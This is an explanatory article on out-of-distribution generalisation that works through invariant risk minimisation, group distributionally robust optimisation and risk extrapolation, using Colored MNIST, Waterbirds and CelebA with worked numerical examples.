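# Risk extrapolation and other cross-environment penalties on risks and gradients

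## Learning from several environments: the terms and the test task

A model that learns to predict labels from examples usually trains on one pool of data, on the assumption that future data will be similar. The pool often combines several sources, such as photographs from different countries, scans from different hospitals, or readings from different years. Out-of-distribution generalisation (many papers say "domain generalisation") is the problem of training on some sources so that the model also works on a source that was not in the training data. One group of methods keeps the sources separate during training and penalises the model for behaving differently across them.

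### Cows on grass

In the standard example, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-labelling service photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and no animal. Their main experiment used camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife from a fixed spot. A classifier mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both, so the change of scene is the more likely cause.

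Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the cow into a thought experiment. A network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape, and it then fails on a cow on sand. Suppose, though, that the pictures come from two countries, and that cows stand on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but it varies, and the variation is a clue that one should not trust it. (Later papers tend to merge the two stories. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, credit Beery and colleagues with the cow-and-camel network.)

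The problem persists in larger models. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested two widely used image encoders, CLIP and SigLIP 2, on Waterbirds, a two-class task whose images show water birds and land birds pasted onto matching or mismatching backgrounds. Without further training, both encoders were right about 51% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background, which is roughly chance, compared with averages of 74.5% and 72.4%. Zaazou and Thomas raised accuracy on the worst combination above 90% by training the encoders further on synthetic composites. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found the same kind of shortcut when it tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about real images.

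### The terms

An **environment** is one source or condition of data, with its own distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Two random halves of one dataset do not count as two environments, because they share a distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize standard practice for discarding information about environments. Different people wrote the digits in the original NIST collection under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST, a popular dataset derived from it, shuffled the digits from different writers together. Shuffling makes the test set resemble the training set, but it removes the information needed to tell what stayed the same across writers.

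The **risk** of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss on one example and the average runs over the data of environment e. The aim is a predictor whose largest risk is small over all relevant environments, including the unseen ones. Some restriction on "all relevant" is unavoidable. As Ahuja and colleagues point out, for any yes-or-no classifier one can imagine an environment in which every label is the opposite of its answer, and there it is wrong every time.

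**Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the average loss in many small steps. At each step the training program computes the **gradient**, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Each environment has its own gradient, and ERM follows the average. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) states that gradient descent tends to pick up strong, simple correlations. It cannot separate the cow from the grass if both predict the label.

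A **spurious feature** is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. Its correlation with the label is real in the training data. An **invariant predictor** relies only on relations that are the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example. A cause X₁ has variance σ², which differs between environments. The label Y is X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ². A consequence X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁, whatever σ² is. The best prediction from both variables puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. With σ² = 10 those weights are 0.09 and 0.91; with σ² = 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. X₂ is therefore much more useful than X₁ in both training environments, and ERM gives it most of the weight. If something else sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, any predictor with weight on X₂ is useless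 there.

### Two kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels is P(X) times P(Y|X), and either factor can change. **Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. **Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies both terms to the whole family of environments, including unseen ones.

For covariate shift, suppose the only input is whether the animal's outline has a hump. The numbers are made up.

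| Covariate shift | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures with a hump | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Share of camels among pictures with a hump | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of camels among pictures without one | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Environment B has far more camels, but a hump indicates a camel in both environments. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a harder case, in which the training set consists of photographs of cats and dogs and the test set consists of cartoons. The rule for what counts as a cat is the same, but the model was not trained on anything like the test images.

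In an example of concept shift, the only input is the background, and half the animals in each environment are cows. In environment A, 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on grass. In environment B, 80% of cows and 20% of camels do, and in a new environment, 10% of cows and 90% of camels do.

| Concept shift | Environment A | Environment B | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures on grass | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
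| Share of cows among pictures on grass | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Share of cows among pictures on sand | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Nothing about the backgrounds themselves has changed, only what they predict.

Covariate shift and concept shift are seldom cleanly separated in real data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which proposed one of the main penalties on risks, assumes that both can occur together. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark of shifts in graph data, reports that large concept shifts could be produced only by allowing covariate shifts as well. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined where the environments' inputs do not overlap. If the training environment has no cartoons, for example, its data do not define P(Y|X) for a cartoon, so there is no value to compare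 with the test environment's. They instead pair inputs from one environment with nearby inputs from the other and compare the labels within each pair.

### Colored MNIST

Most of the methods to come share a test task, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST. The original images are grey. The recipe for the coloured version is:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
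2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Choose a colour by copying the final label and flipping the copy with probability p. Colour the digit red if the result is 1 and green if it is 0.

There are two training environments, with p = 0.1 and p = 0.2, and one test environment, with p = 0.9. Colour therefore agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. Some papers, including *Fishr* (2021), swap red and green in their descriptions, which makes no difference.

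A model that uses only the digit's shape can be right on at most 75% of images in any environment, because deliberate noise makes the final label differ from the preliminary one in the other 25%. A model that uses only colour is right on 85% of images across the two training environments, but on only 10% in the test environment. ERM favours colour because it gives higher accuracy in training. When *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) ran ERM on the task and chose its settings using training data alone, the test score was 10.0%, the same as a model that ignored the digits would get.

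A model that uses only shape can score at most 75% in the test environment. A model that reversed the link between colour and label seen in training would score 90% there, but nothing in the training data could justify the reversal. In practice the limit for shape-only models is slightly lower. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on grey images, which removes the colour cue, and it reached 73.0%.

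In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. A few lines of arithmetic then give the whole distribution, and Colored MNIST turns out to contain both kinds of shift.

| | Colour agrees 90% (training) | Colour agrees 80% (training) | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
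| Share of images that are 5–9 and red, or 0–4 and green | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance of label 1 for a red 5–9 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Chance of label 1 for a green 5–9 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

The first row shows a mild change in P(X). The proportions of red images and of high digits stay at about a half throughout, and only the pairing of color with digit changes. The other two rows show a change in P(Y|X), which is very large in the test environment.

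In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape only because of the label noise in step 2; without it, shape would predict the label perfectly. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets with human labels have no such noise, and that their invariant features contain everything the input can reveal about the label. Success on Colored MNIST may therefore be weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary image classification.

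### IRM and IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the task to test **invariant risk minimisation** (IRM). IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from those features. It minimises the sum of the training risks while requiring w to be the best possible classifier on those features in every training environment. Shape meets this condition, but colour does not, because the best prediction from colour is more confident where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time than where it agrees 80%. Without the condition, IRM reduces to ERM.

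Finding such a pair means solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. In **IRMv1**, Φ is the entire predictor, the classifier is the fixed number w = 1, and training minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The penalty is zero in an environment if multiplying every output by a number slightly above or below 1 would not lower the risk there. The penalty weight is λ.

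Rescaling the outputs is a much weaker check than trying every possible classifier, and Kamath and colleagues found a two-bit case where relying on it raises the test risk. They cut the label noise to 10% and let colour agree with the label 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. In a test where colour agrees 10% of the time, the exact form of IRM had a risk of 0.18, ERM, which ignores the environments, had 0.28, and the version of IRM that checks only rescaling had 0.38. IRMv1 has the same fault. These results are for exact distributions, so more data would not have helped.

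### What a penalty does

Most of the later methods use an objective of the same form as IRMv1's, which is the average or summed risk plus λ times some measure of disagreement between environments. When λ = 0, the objective is ERM. Increasing λ favors solutions with less disagreement, even if their loss on the training data is higher.

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST illustrates the exchange numerically. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. One predictor uses only colour and outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green. The other uses only shape and outputs 0.5 for high digits and −0.5 for low ones. In the table, "Derivative" is the quantity that IRMv1 squares.

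| | Colour agrees 90% (training) | Colour agrees 80% (training) | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour predictor: risk | 0.185 | 0.325 | 1.305 |
| Colour predictor: derivative | −0.07 | +0.07 | +1.05 |
| Shape predictor: risk | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Shape predictor: derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over the two training environments, the colour predictor's risks sum to 0.51 and the shape predictor's to 0.75, so ERM picks colour. The IRMv1 penalty adds 0.0098λ to the colour predictor's total (0.07² for each environment) and nothing to the shape predictor's, so shape has the lower total once λ exceeds about 24.5. Switching to shape roughly doubles the risk in the first environment, from 0.185 to 0.375, which would look like a failure to anyone watching only the training loss.

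The penalty has to be combined with the ordinary risk term, because a predictor that always outputs 0 also has a penalty of zero. Its risk is 0.5 and its derivative is 0 in every environment, so only the risk term counts against it. λ therefore has to be chosen carefully, and its value can be very large. *Fishr* reports that the random search Arjovsky and colleagues ran for Colored MNIST selected a penalty weight of about 91,257, applied after a warm-up of 190 passes through the data.

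The same table roughly shows which quantities the later methods act on. Some act on the risks, which are 0.185 and 0.325 here. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the larger risk, and risk extrapolation penalises the difference between the two.

Other methods use the gradients. The colour predictor's two derivatives are equal and opposite, so they average to zero, and a method that follows only the average, as ERM does, does not detect the conflict. The AND-mask blocks updates to weights whose gradients differ in sign across environments. IGA and Fish align the environments' average gradients, and Fishr matches the within-environment variance of the gradients across environments.

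When the invariant features fully determine the label, a model can rely slightly on the background and still make no training errors in any environment, so there is no difference in error rates to penalise. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an information bottleneck, which constrains the representation to keep as little information about the input as the prediction task allows.

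## Group DRO: minimising the worst training risk

ERM minimises the average of the training risks, so a model can do badly in a small environment as long as it does well in the large ones. **Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) minimises the largest risk instead:

min_θ max_e R_e(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. The objective is slightly older than the paper that most later work builds on, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. That paper contributed a stable training algorithm and an account of when the objective helps a neural network. Its "groups" can be environments, or they can be finer slices of the data, such as all pictures of land birds over water. Much depends on which of the two one uses.

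### From the worst environment to the worst mixture

Suppose the test data are a mixture of the training environments, with a share q_e from each environment e. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. Risk is an average over examples, so it is linear in the distribution, and the risk on the mixture is Σ_e q_e R_e(θ). A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is there. Hence

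max_q Σ_e q_e R_e(θ) = max_e R_e(θ).

Minimising the largest training risk therefore also minimises the worst-case risk over all mixtures of the training environments. The colour predictor from the previous section had training risks of 0.185 and 0.325. Its risk is 0.255 on an equal mixture and at most 0.325 on any mixture.

Other forms of distributionally robust optimisation guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues object that this set can contain implausible distributions, and that training against them makes a model too pessimistic. Group DRO uses a more realistic set, mixtures of known groups, but it requires a group label for every training example. The model does not need these labels at test time.

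### The algorithm

The obvious procedure is to train at each step on whichever group currently has the largest loss. An earlier algorithm did this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight q_g for every group and changes the weights gradually. One step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
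2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

With the same risks of 0.185 and 0.325, a fixed model and η_q = 1, updating both weights together moves them from 0.50 each to 0.47 and 0.53 after one round, and to 0.20 and 0.80 after ten. In training, the model changes too. The group with more weight contributes more to the gradient, so its loss falls, and the weights settle once the losses are equal. If one group's loss stays higher however the model changes, nearly all the weight ends up on that group.

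Using exponential weights amounts to minimising a smoothed version of the maximum risk. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that weights proportional to exp(ηR_e) correspond to minimising (1/η) log Σ_e exp(ηR_e). With m groups, this quantity exceeds the largest risk by at most (log m)/η, which is less than 0.01 for two groups and η = 100.

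Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex in the model's weights, the average of the models visited over T steps approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds, the task with birds pasted onto backgrounds, for these experiments. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. In the training set, 95% of water birds are on water and 95% of land birds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

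CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The label here is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. On both tasks, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other pictures, and measured its accuracy on whichever of the four groups had the lowest accuracy.

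| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| One pass through the data | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Best settings on validation data | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 |

With the usual settings, ERM and group DRO both classified practically every training image correctly, including the rare ones. If the loss on every training image is close to zero, so is the largest group loss, and a model that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The group weights can't help either, since a zero gradient stays zero whatever weight multiplies it. The problem is generalisation, because a large network can memorise 56 pictures of water birds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

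(The Waterbirds numbers do not quite fit this account. Group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM even with the usual settings, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the result as no improvement. The argument only says that both objectives are satisfied at the end of training, and two procedures may well reach different networks that both fit perfectly.)

The second row shows results with a much larger penalty on the squared size of the weights, 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA instead of the usual 0.0001. With this penalty, the network can no longer fit every training example. ERM makes its errors in the rare groups, where they add little to the average loss, and its training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept that figure at 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to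 new images. Stopping training after one pass through the data, instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for CelebA, works in much the same way.

Even then, small groups generalise worse than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

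A good part of the gain on these two tasks comes from showing the network the rare groups more often. When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, with otherwise standard training, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and words like "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Equal sampling reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. For convex losses, some fixed set of group weights always gives the group DRO solution, but finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first. For other losses, there may be no such set.

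All the methods in the comparison benefited from Waterbirds validation images that were balanced across backgrounds, like the test images. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data. Later work broadly supports the gains. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than a popular alternative that retrains only a network's last layer, but took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, about half of the minority examples were still misclassified after group DRO, and accuracy on the majority fell.

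### What the guarantee covers

If a model's largest risk over the training groups is r, its risk is at most r on test data drawn from any mixture of those groups. This bound holds for the true risks, but the risks measured on the training set can be far too low, as with the 56 water birds. The bound does not cover a correlation stronger or weaker than any seen in training.

Colored MNIST is such a case if the groups are its two training environments. In every mixture of the two, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. In the test environment they agree 10% of the time, which is far outside that range.

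In the two-bit version of the task, the group DRO solution is the predictor with the lowest possible risk in the 80% environment. Its risk is 0.264 there and 0.182 in the 90% environment, so no predictor can have a smaller worst training risk. This predictor follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, so it is right on only 10% of test images. Its test risk is 0.834, compared with 0.375 for a predictor that uses shape alone. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports a similar preference for colour in networks trained on the real images, and proposes letting some mixture weights go negative, which the next section discusses.

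Group DRO instead selects the shape predictor if the groups are the four combinations of label and colour. Mixtures of these groups include every strength of correlation, from colour always agreeing with the label to colour never agreeing. The shape predictor has a risk of 0.375 in each group. In an equal mixture of the four, colour carries no information about the label, so no predictor can have a risk below 0.375 on that mixture, and none can have a lower worst-group risk than shape. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) ran Colored MNIST with these groups and found a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO and 3.4% for ERM.

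Waterbirds and CelebA use groups of this second kind. Success on them is evidence that group DRO can remove a model's dependence on a spurious feature that somebody has already identified and labelled. These datasets don't test whether group DRO can discover such a feature by comparing environments, which is the harder problem IRM was designed to solve.

Labelling the feature takes effort, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that the groups become very small when there are several spurious features. Five yes-or-no attributes and a yes-or-no label make 64 groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained with 64 such groups on CelebA, using lipstick as a stand-in for gender and four irrelevant attributes. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8%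 with ERM. So the method tolerates some imprecision in the groups, at least when the attributes include a good stand-in.

The guarantee also assumes that each group looks the same at test time as in training. Jo and colleagues broke this assumption with a version of CelebA in which the blond men wear no glasses in the training set but all wear them in the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8% on this version, against 89.3% on the ordinary one. A milder change on Waterbirds, from ducks and other waterfowl in training to seabirds in testing, lowered accuracy by only two or three points once they had corrected some mislabelled species. To address such shifts, they train against small shifts in each example's internal features as well as against changed proportions, with larger shifts for smaller groups. This raised accuracy on the CelebA test with glasses to 72.1%, still well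 below the result without the shift.

### Losses that are not comparable

Group DRO puts weight on the group with the highest loss, which makes sense only if a high loss means the model is doing badly and could do better. The best-supported recent result on the method concerns speech recognition, where a high loss often doesn't mean this. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained two multilingual speech models on several sets of languages, with each language as a group. The usual loss for this task grows with the length of the recording. Spanish had many long recordings and so received a large weight, although the models recognised it better than most other languages.

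Group DRO had a higher error rate on the worst language than ordinary training in seven of 14 combinations of model and data, and a higher average error rate in all 14. In one case the error rate on the worst language rose from 66.9% to 105.4% (it can pass 100% because extra characters count as errors). Bartelds and colleagues examined a run in which the group weights stayed almost entirely on a single language for long periods.

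The method changes group DRO in two ways. Each batch contains about the same total length of audio, and the exponent in the weight update becomes η_q ℓ/(q_g + α), so that a group that already has a large weight gains more slowly. The constant α controls the strength of this effect. With both changes, the error rate on the worst language was lower than under ordinary training in all 14 settings, with the largest drop from 97.2% to 51.4%. Removing either change undid most or all of the improvement. The number of settings and the identified cause make this stronger evidence than an improvement on one benchmark.

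### Language models and human preferences

Developers of language models have used group DRO to decide how much of each kind of text to train on. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) describes the best-known method, DoReMi, which trains a small model with group DRO and uses the resulting weights to select data for a larger one. The weights can depend heavily on how long the small model trains. In a test reported in *Chameleon* (2025), the share for scientific preprints fell from 0.251 after 1,000 steps to 0.057 after 10,000. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) also reports erratic weights, and says DoReMi uses 87 times as much computation as its own method. Both papers propose competitors to DoReMi, so their criticisms warrant some caution.

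In *GRAPE*, Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025) give more weight to the target tasks whose loss is falling most slowly relative to its current value, rather than comparing raw losses. They then choose the training text that helps those tasks. They report better results than their baselines on six reasoning benchmarks.

For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Panaganti and colleagues group the problems by how often the model currently solves them, and give the harder groups more weight. The share of benchmark problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for one with 8 billion, using the best checkpoint of each run. Because the groups are levels of difficulty that shift as the model learns, these gains reflect more efficient training and provide little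 evidence about performance in unseen environments.

The groups can also be groups of people. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a language model on pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, and minimise the loss for the group where it is highest. This improved results for the worst-off groups on survey data from several countries, but they caution that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. *TPO* (2026) extends the idea to changes within each group, much as Jo and colleagues did for images.

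Minimising the highest group loss can leave the other groups worse off than necessary. If one group's loss stays high, the group DRO objective doesn't reward reducing the other groups' losses once they are below it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead compare each group with the best fixed choice for that group, and prove a bound that holds for all groups at once, even when they overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice was worth 1.08 times what the method delivered, compared with 1.28 times for a standard method that ignores groups.

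## Risk extrapolation: making training risks equal

Group DRO protects against mixtures of the training environments, but the test environment of Colored MNIST lies outside those mixtures, further along the line through the two training environments. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first training environment and 80% in the second. Seven more steps of 10 percentage points in the same direction lead to the test environment's 10%.

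Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed **risk extrapolation** (REx) in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They assume that future environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, but that the differences may be larger, and REx trains a model for these larger differences. Their paper gives two versions. Minimax REx (**MM-REx**) extends group DRO, and variance REx (**V-REx**) adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks.

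### Mixtures with negative weights

Group DRO minimises the largest possible value of Σ_e q_e R_e, where the weights q_e add up to 1 and none is below zero. MM-REx lowers that bound from zero to a negative number, λ_min:

R_MM-REx(θ) = max_q Σ_e q_e R_e(θ), with Σ_e q_e = 1 and every q_e ≥ λ_min.

The maximum has a simple form. With m environments, each must receive at least λ_min, which leaves 1 − mλ_min to hand out. The total is highest if all of that goes to the environment with the largest risk. Hence

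R_MM-REx(θ) = (1 − mλ_min) max_e R_e(θ) + λ_min Σ_e R_e(θ).

With three environments and λ_min = −1, for example, the worst environment has a weight of 3 and the other two have −1 each.

The same expression can be rearranged as the largest risk plus m|λ_min| times the gap between the largest risk and the average. At λ_min = 0 the gap has no weight, and the objective is group DRO. As λ_min falls below 0, the gap gets more weight, until only predictors with equal risks in all the training environments can minimise the objective. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, add that λ_min can also be positive. If λ_min = 1/m, every environment must have the same weight, and the objective is the average risk that ERM minimises (for environments of equal size). ERM, group DRO and MM-REx therefore differ only in the value of λ_min.

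### The risk plane

We can picture a distribution as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of each input-label pair. Three training environments then form the corners of a triangle. Group DRO covers this triangle, which is the convex hull of the three points. MM-REx covers a larger triangle with the same shape and centre, whose sides are 1 − mλ_min times as long.

We can plot a model's risk as a height above each point. Risk is linear in the distribution, so the heights form a flat surface, which Krueger and colleagues call the "risk plane". If the training risks differ, the plane is tilted, and the risk keeps growing farther out in the uphill direction. Making the training risks equal levels the plane, so the risk is the same at every point, however far from the training data.

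With two environments, the sheet is a line. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the colour predictor had training risks of 0.185 and 0.325, a rise of 0.14 in one step from the first environment to the second. Seven more steps add 0.98, which gives 1.305, exactly its risk in the test environment. The shape predictor's risk is 0.375 in every environment, so its line is flat.

Some points in the larger triangle are not possible distributions. In Colored MNIST, one step in the opposite direction, from 80% agreement past 90%, leads to an environment where colour always agrees with the label. Another step would require 110% agreement, and so a negative probability for the images whose colour and label disagree. MM-REx includes such points whenever λ_min is below −1, so its objective is not always a worst case over possible environments.

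Negative weights also make the optimisation harder. A convex function multiplied by a negative number is concave, so the combined objective may have several local minima even for a linear model, and the convergence proof of Sagawa and colleagues no longer applies. In *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) study the same objective, which they call NegDRO, for linear models with squared error. They prove that, if the inputs vary between environments in certain ways, every point where the gradient vanishes is close to one particular predictor when −λ_min is large, so ordinary gradient descent can find it. The bound on the distance to that predictor is proportional to 1/(1 + m|λ_min|). Their proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

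### The variance penalty

V-REx drops the maximum and minimises

R_V-REx(θ) = Σ_e R_e(θ) + β · Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ)),

where the variance is (1/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)², R̄ is the mean training risk, and β is the penalty weight. With β = 0 this is ERM, again for environments of equal size.

The gradient shows what the penalty does during training. If one risk R_e changes slightly, the variance changes by (2/m)(R_e − R̄) times as much. (The mean shifts too, but its effect cancels because the deviations from a mean add up to zero.) The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

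Σ_e [1 + (2β/m)(R_e − R̄)] ∇R_e.

An environment's gradient gets a weight above 1 if the environment's risk is higher than average and below 1 if it is lower. For the colour predictor, the two weights are 1 − 0.07β and 1 + 0.07β, which are 0.3 and 1.7 at β = 10, and −0.4 and 2.4 at β = 20.

An environment's weight becomes negative when its risk is more than m/(2β) below the mean, and its share of the update then pushes its loss up. Group DRO's weights are never negative. It may give an easy environment almost no weight, but raising that environment's loss never improves the objective.

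In Colored MNIST, a model has to be trained to a higher loss on purpose if it is to use shape instead of colour. Switching to shape raises the risk in both training environments, and most in the one where colour works best, which makes the two risks equal. The switch makes the ERM and group DRO objectives worse. V-REx also penalises the difference between the risks, and the switch removes that penalty.

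MM-REx also has negative weights, but it gives every environment except the worst the same weight, λ_min, whether that environment's risk is far below the largest or almost equal to it. The weights jump when another environment becomes the worst. Under V-REx, the weights change gradually and return to 1 as the risks converge. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, and suspect that its smoother gradients are the reason.

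With only two environments, the difference comes down to an exponent. The MM-REx objective equals

R̄ + (½ − λ_min) · |R_1 − R_2|,

and the variance in V-REx equals (R_1 − R_2)²/4. One penalises the absolute difference of the risks and the other penalises its square. With more environments the variance is still half the average squared difference over all pairs, but MM-REx no longer corresponds to an average of absolute differences, because it singles out the largest risk and treats all the others alike.

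Xie and colleagues object that nobody derived V-REx from extrapolation, and they question its name. Their alternative penalises the standard deviation of the risks instead of the variance. They show that for any given model the MM-REx objective equals the average risk plus some multiple of this standard deviation, and they call the two methods equivalent. For two environments the equivalence is exact, since the standard deviation is half the absolute difference between the risks. For more environments it is looser, because the multiple depends on the pattern of the risks. With m environments, the gap between the largest risk and the mean can be anywhere from 1/√(m − 1) to √(m − 1) standard deviations, which for ten environments is from a third to three.

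### Colour against shape

The methods are easiest to compare on a choice between two fixed rules, one that labels images by colour and one that labels them by shape. The risk is the share of images a rule labels wrongly, which follows from how Colored MNIST is built.

| | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error where colour agrees 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Error where colour agrees 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.25 |
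| Average training error | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Largest training error | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the training errors | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Error where colour agrees 10% of the time (test) | 0.90 | 0.25 |

ERM compares 0.15 with 0.25 and chooses colour. Group DRO compares 0.20 with 0.25 and also chooses colour.

For the colour rule, the MM-REx objective is 0.20(1 − λ_min) + 0.10λ_min, or 0.20 − 0.10λ_min. For the shape rule, it is 0.25 for any λ_min. MM-REx therefore chooses shape once λ_min is below −0.5. At −0.5, the extrapolation reaches an environment where colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, which makes it as reliable as shape, and colour is less reliable in environments further out. λ_min would have to be −7 or lower for the set to include the actual test environment, but MM-REx can choose the right rule without extrapolating that far.

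The V-REx objective is the average training error plus β times the variance of the errors. It equals 0.15 + 0.0025β for the colour rule and 0.25 for the shape rule, so the shape rule minimizes it once β exceeds 40. (If the objective uses the sum of the errors instead of the average, the threshold is 80.) Switching from colour to shape raises the average training error by 0.10 but lowers the test error from 0.90 to 0.25.

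A neural network can also combine the two rules, using mostly shape and a little colour. In the two-bit version with squared error, such a model could output 0.5 for high digits and −0.5 for low ones, then add t for red and subtract t for green. ERM sets t to 0.525, and group DRO sets it to 0.45. Under MM-REx, t falls steadily as λ_min decreases and reaches zero at λ_min = −3. Under V-REx (with the average risk), t is 0.525/(1 + 0.01125β), which is 0.25 at β = 100 and 0.04 at β = 1,000 but never reaches zero.

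The difference between the two risks is proportional to t, so its square is proportional to t². When t is small, the squared penalty is much smaller than the benefit of using a little colour, so some colour remains at any finite β. An absolute penalty shrinks no faster than the benefit, so it can remove the colour entirely.

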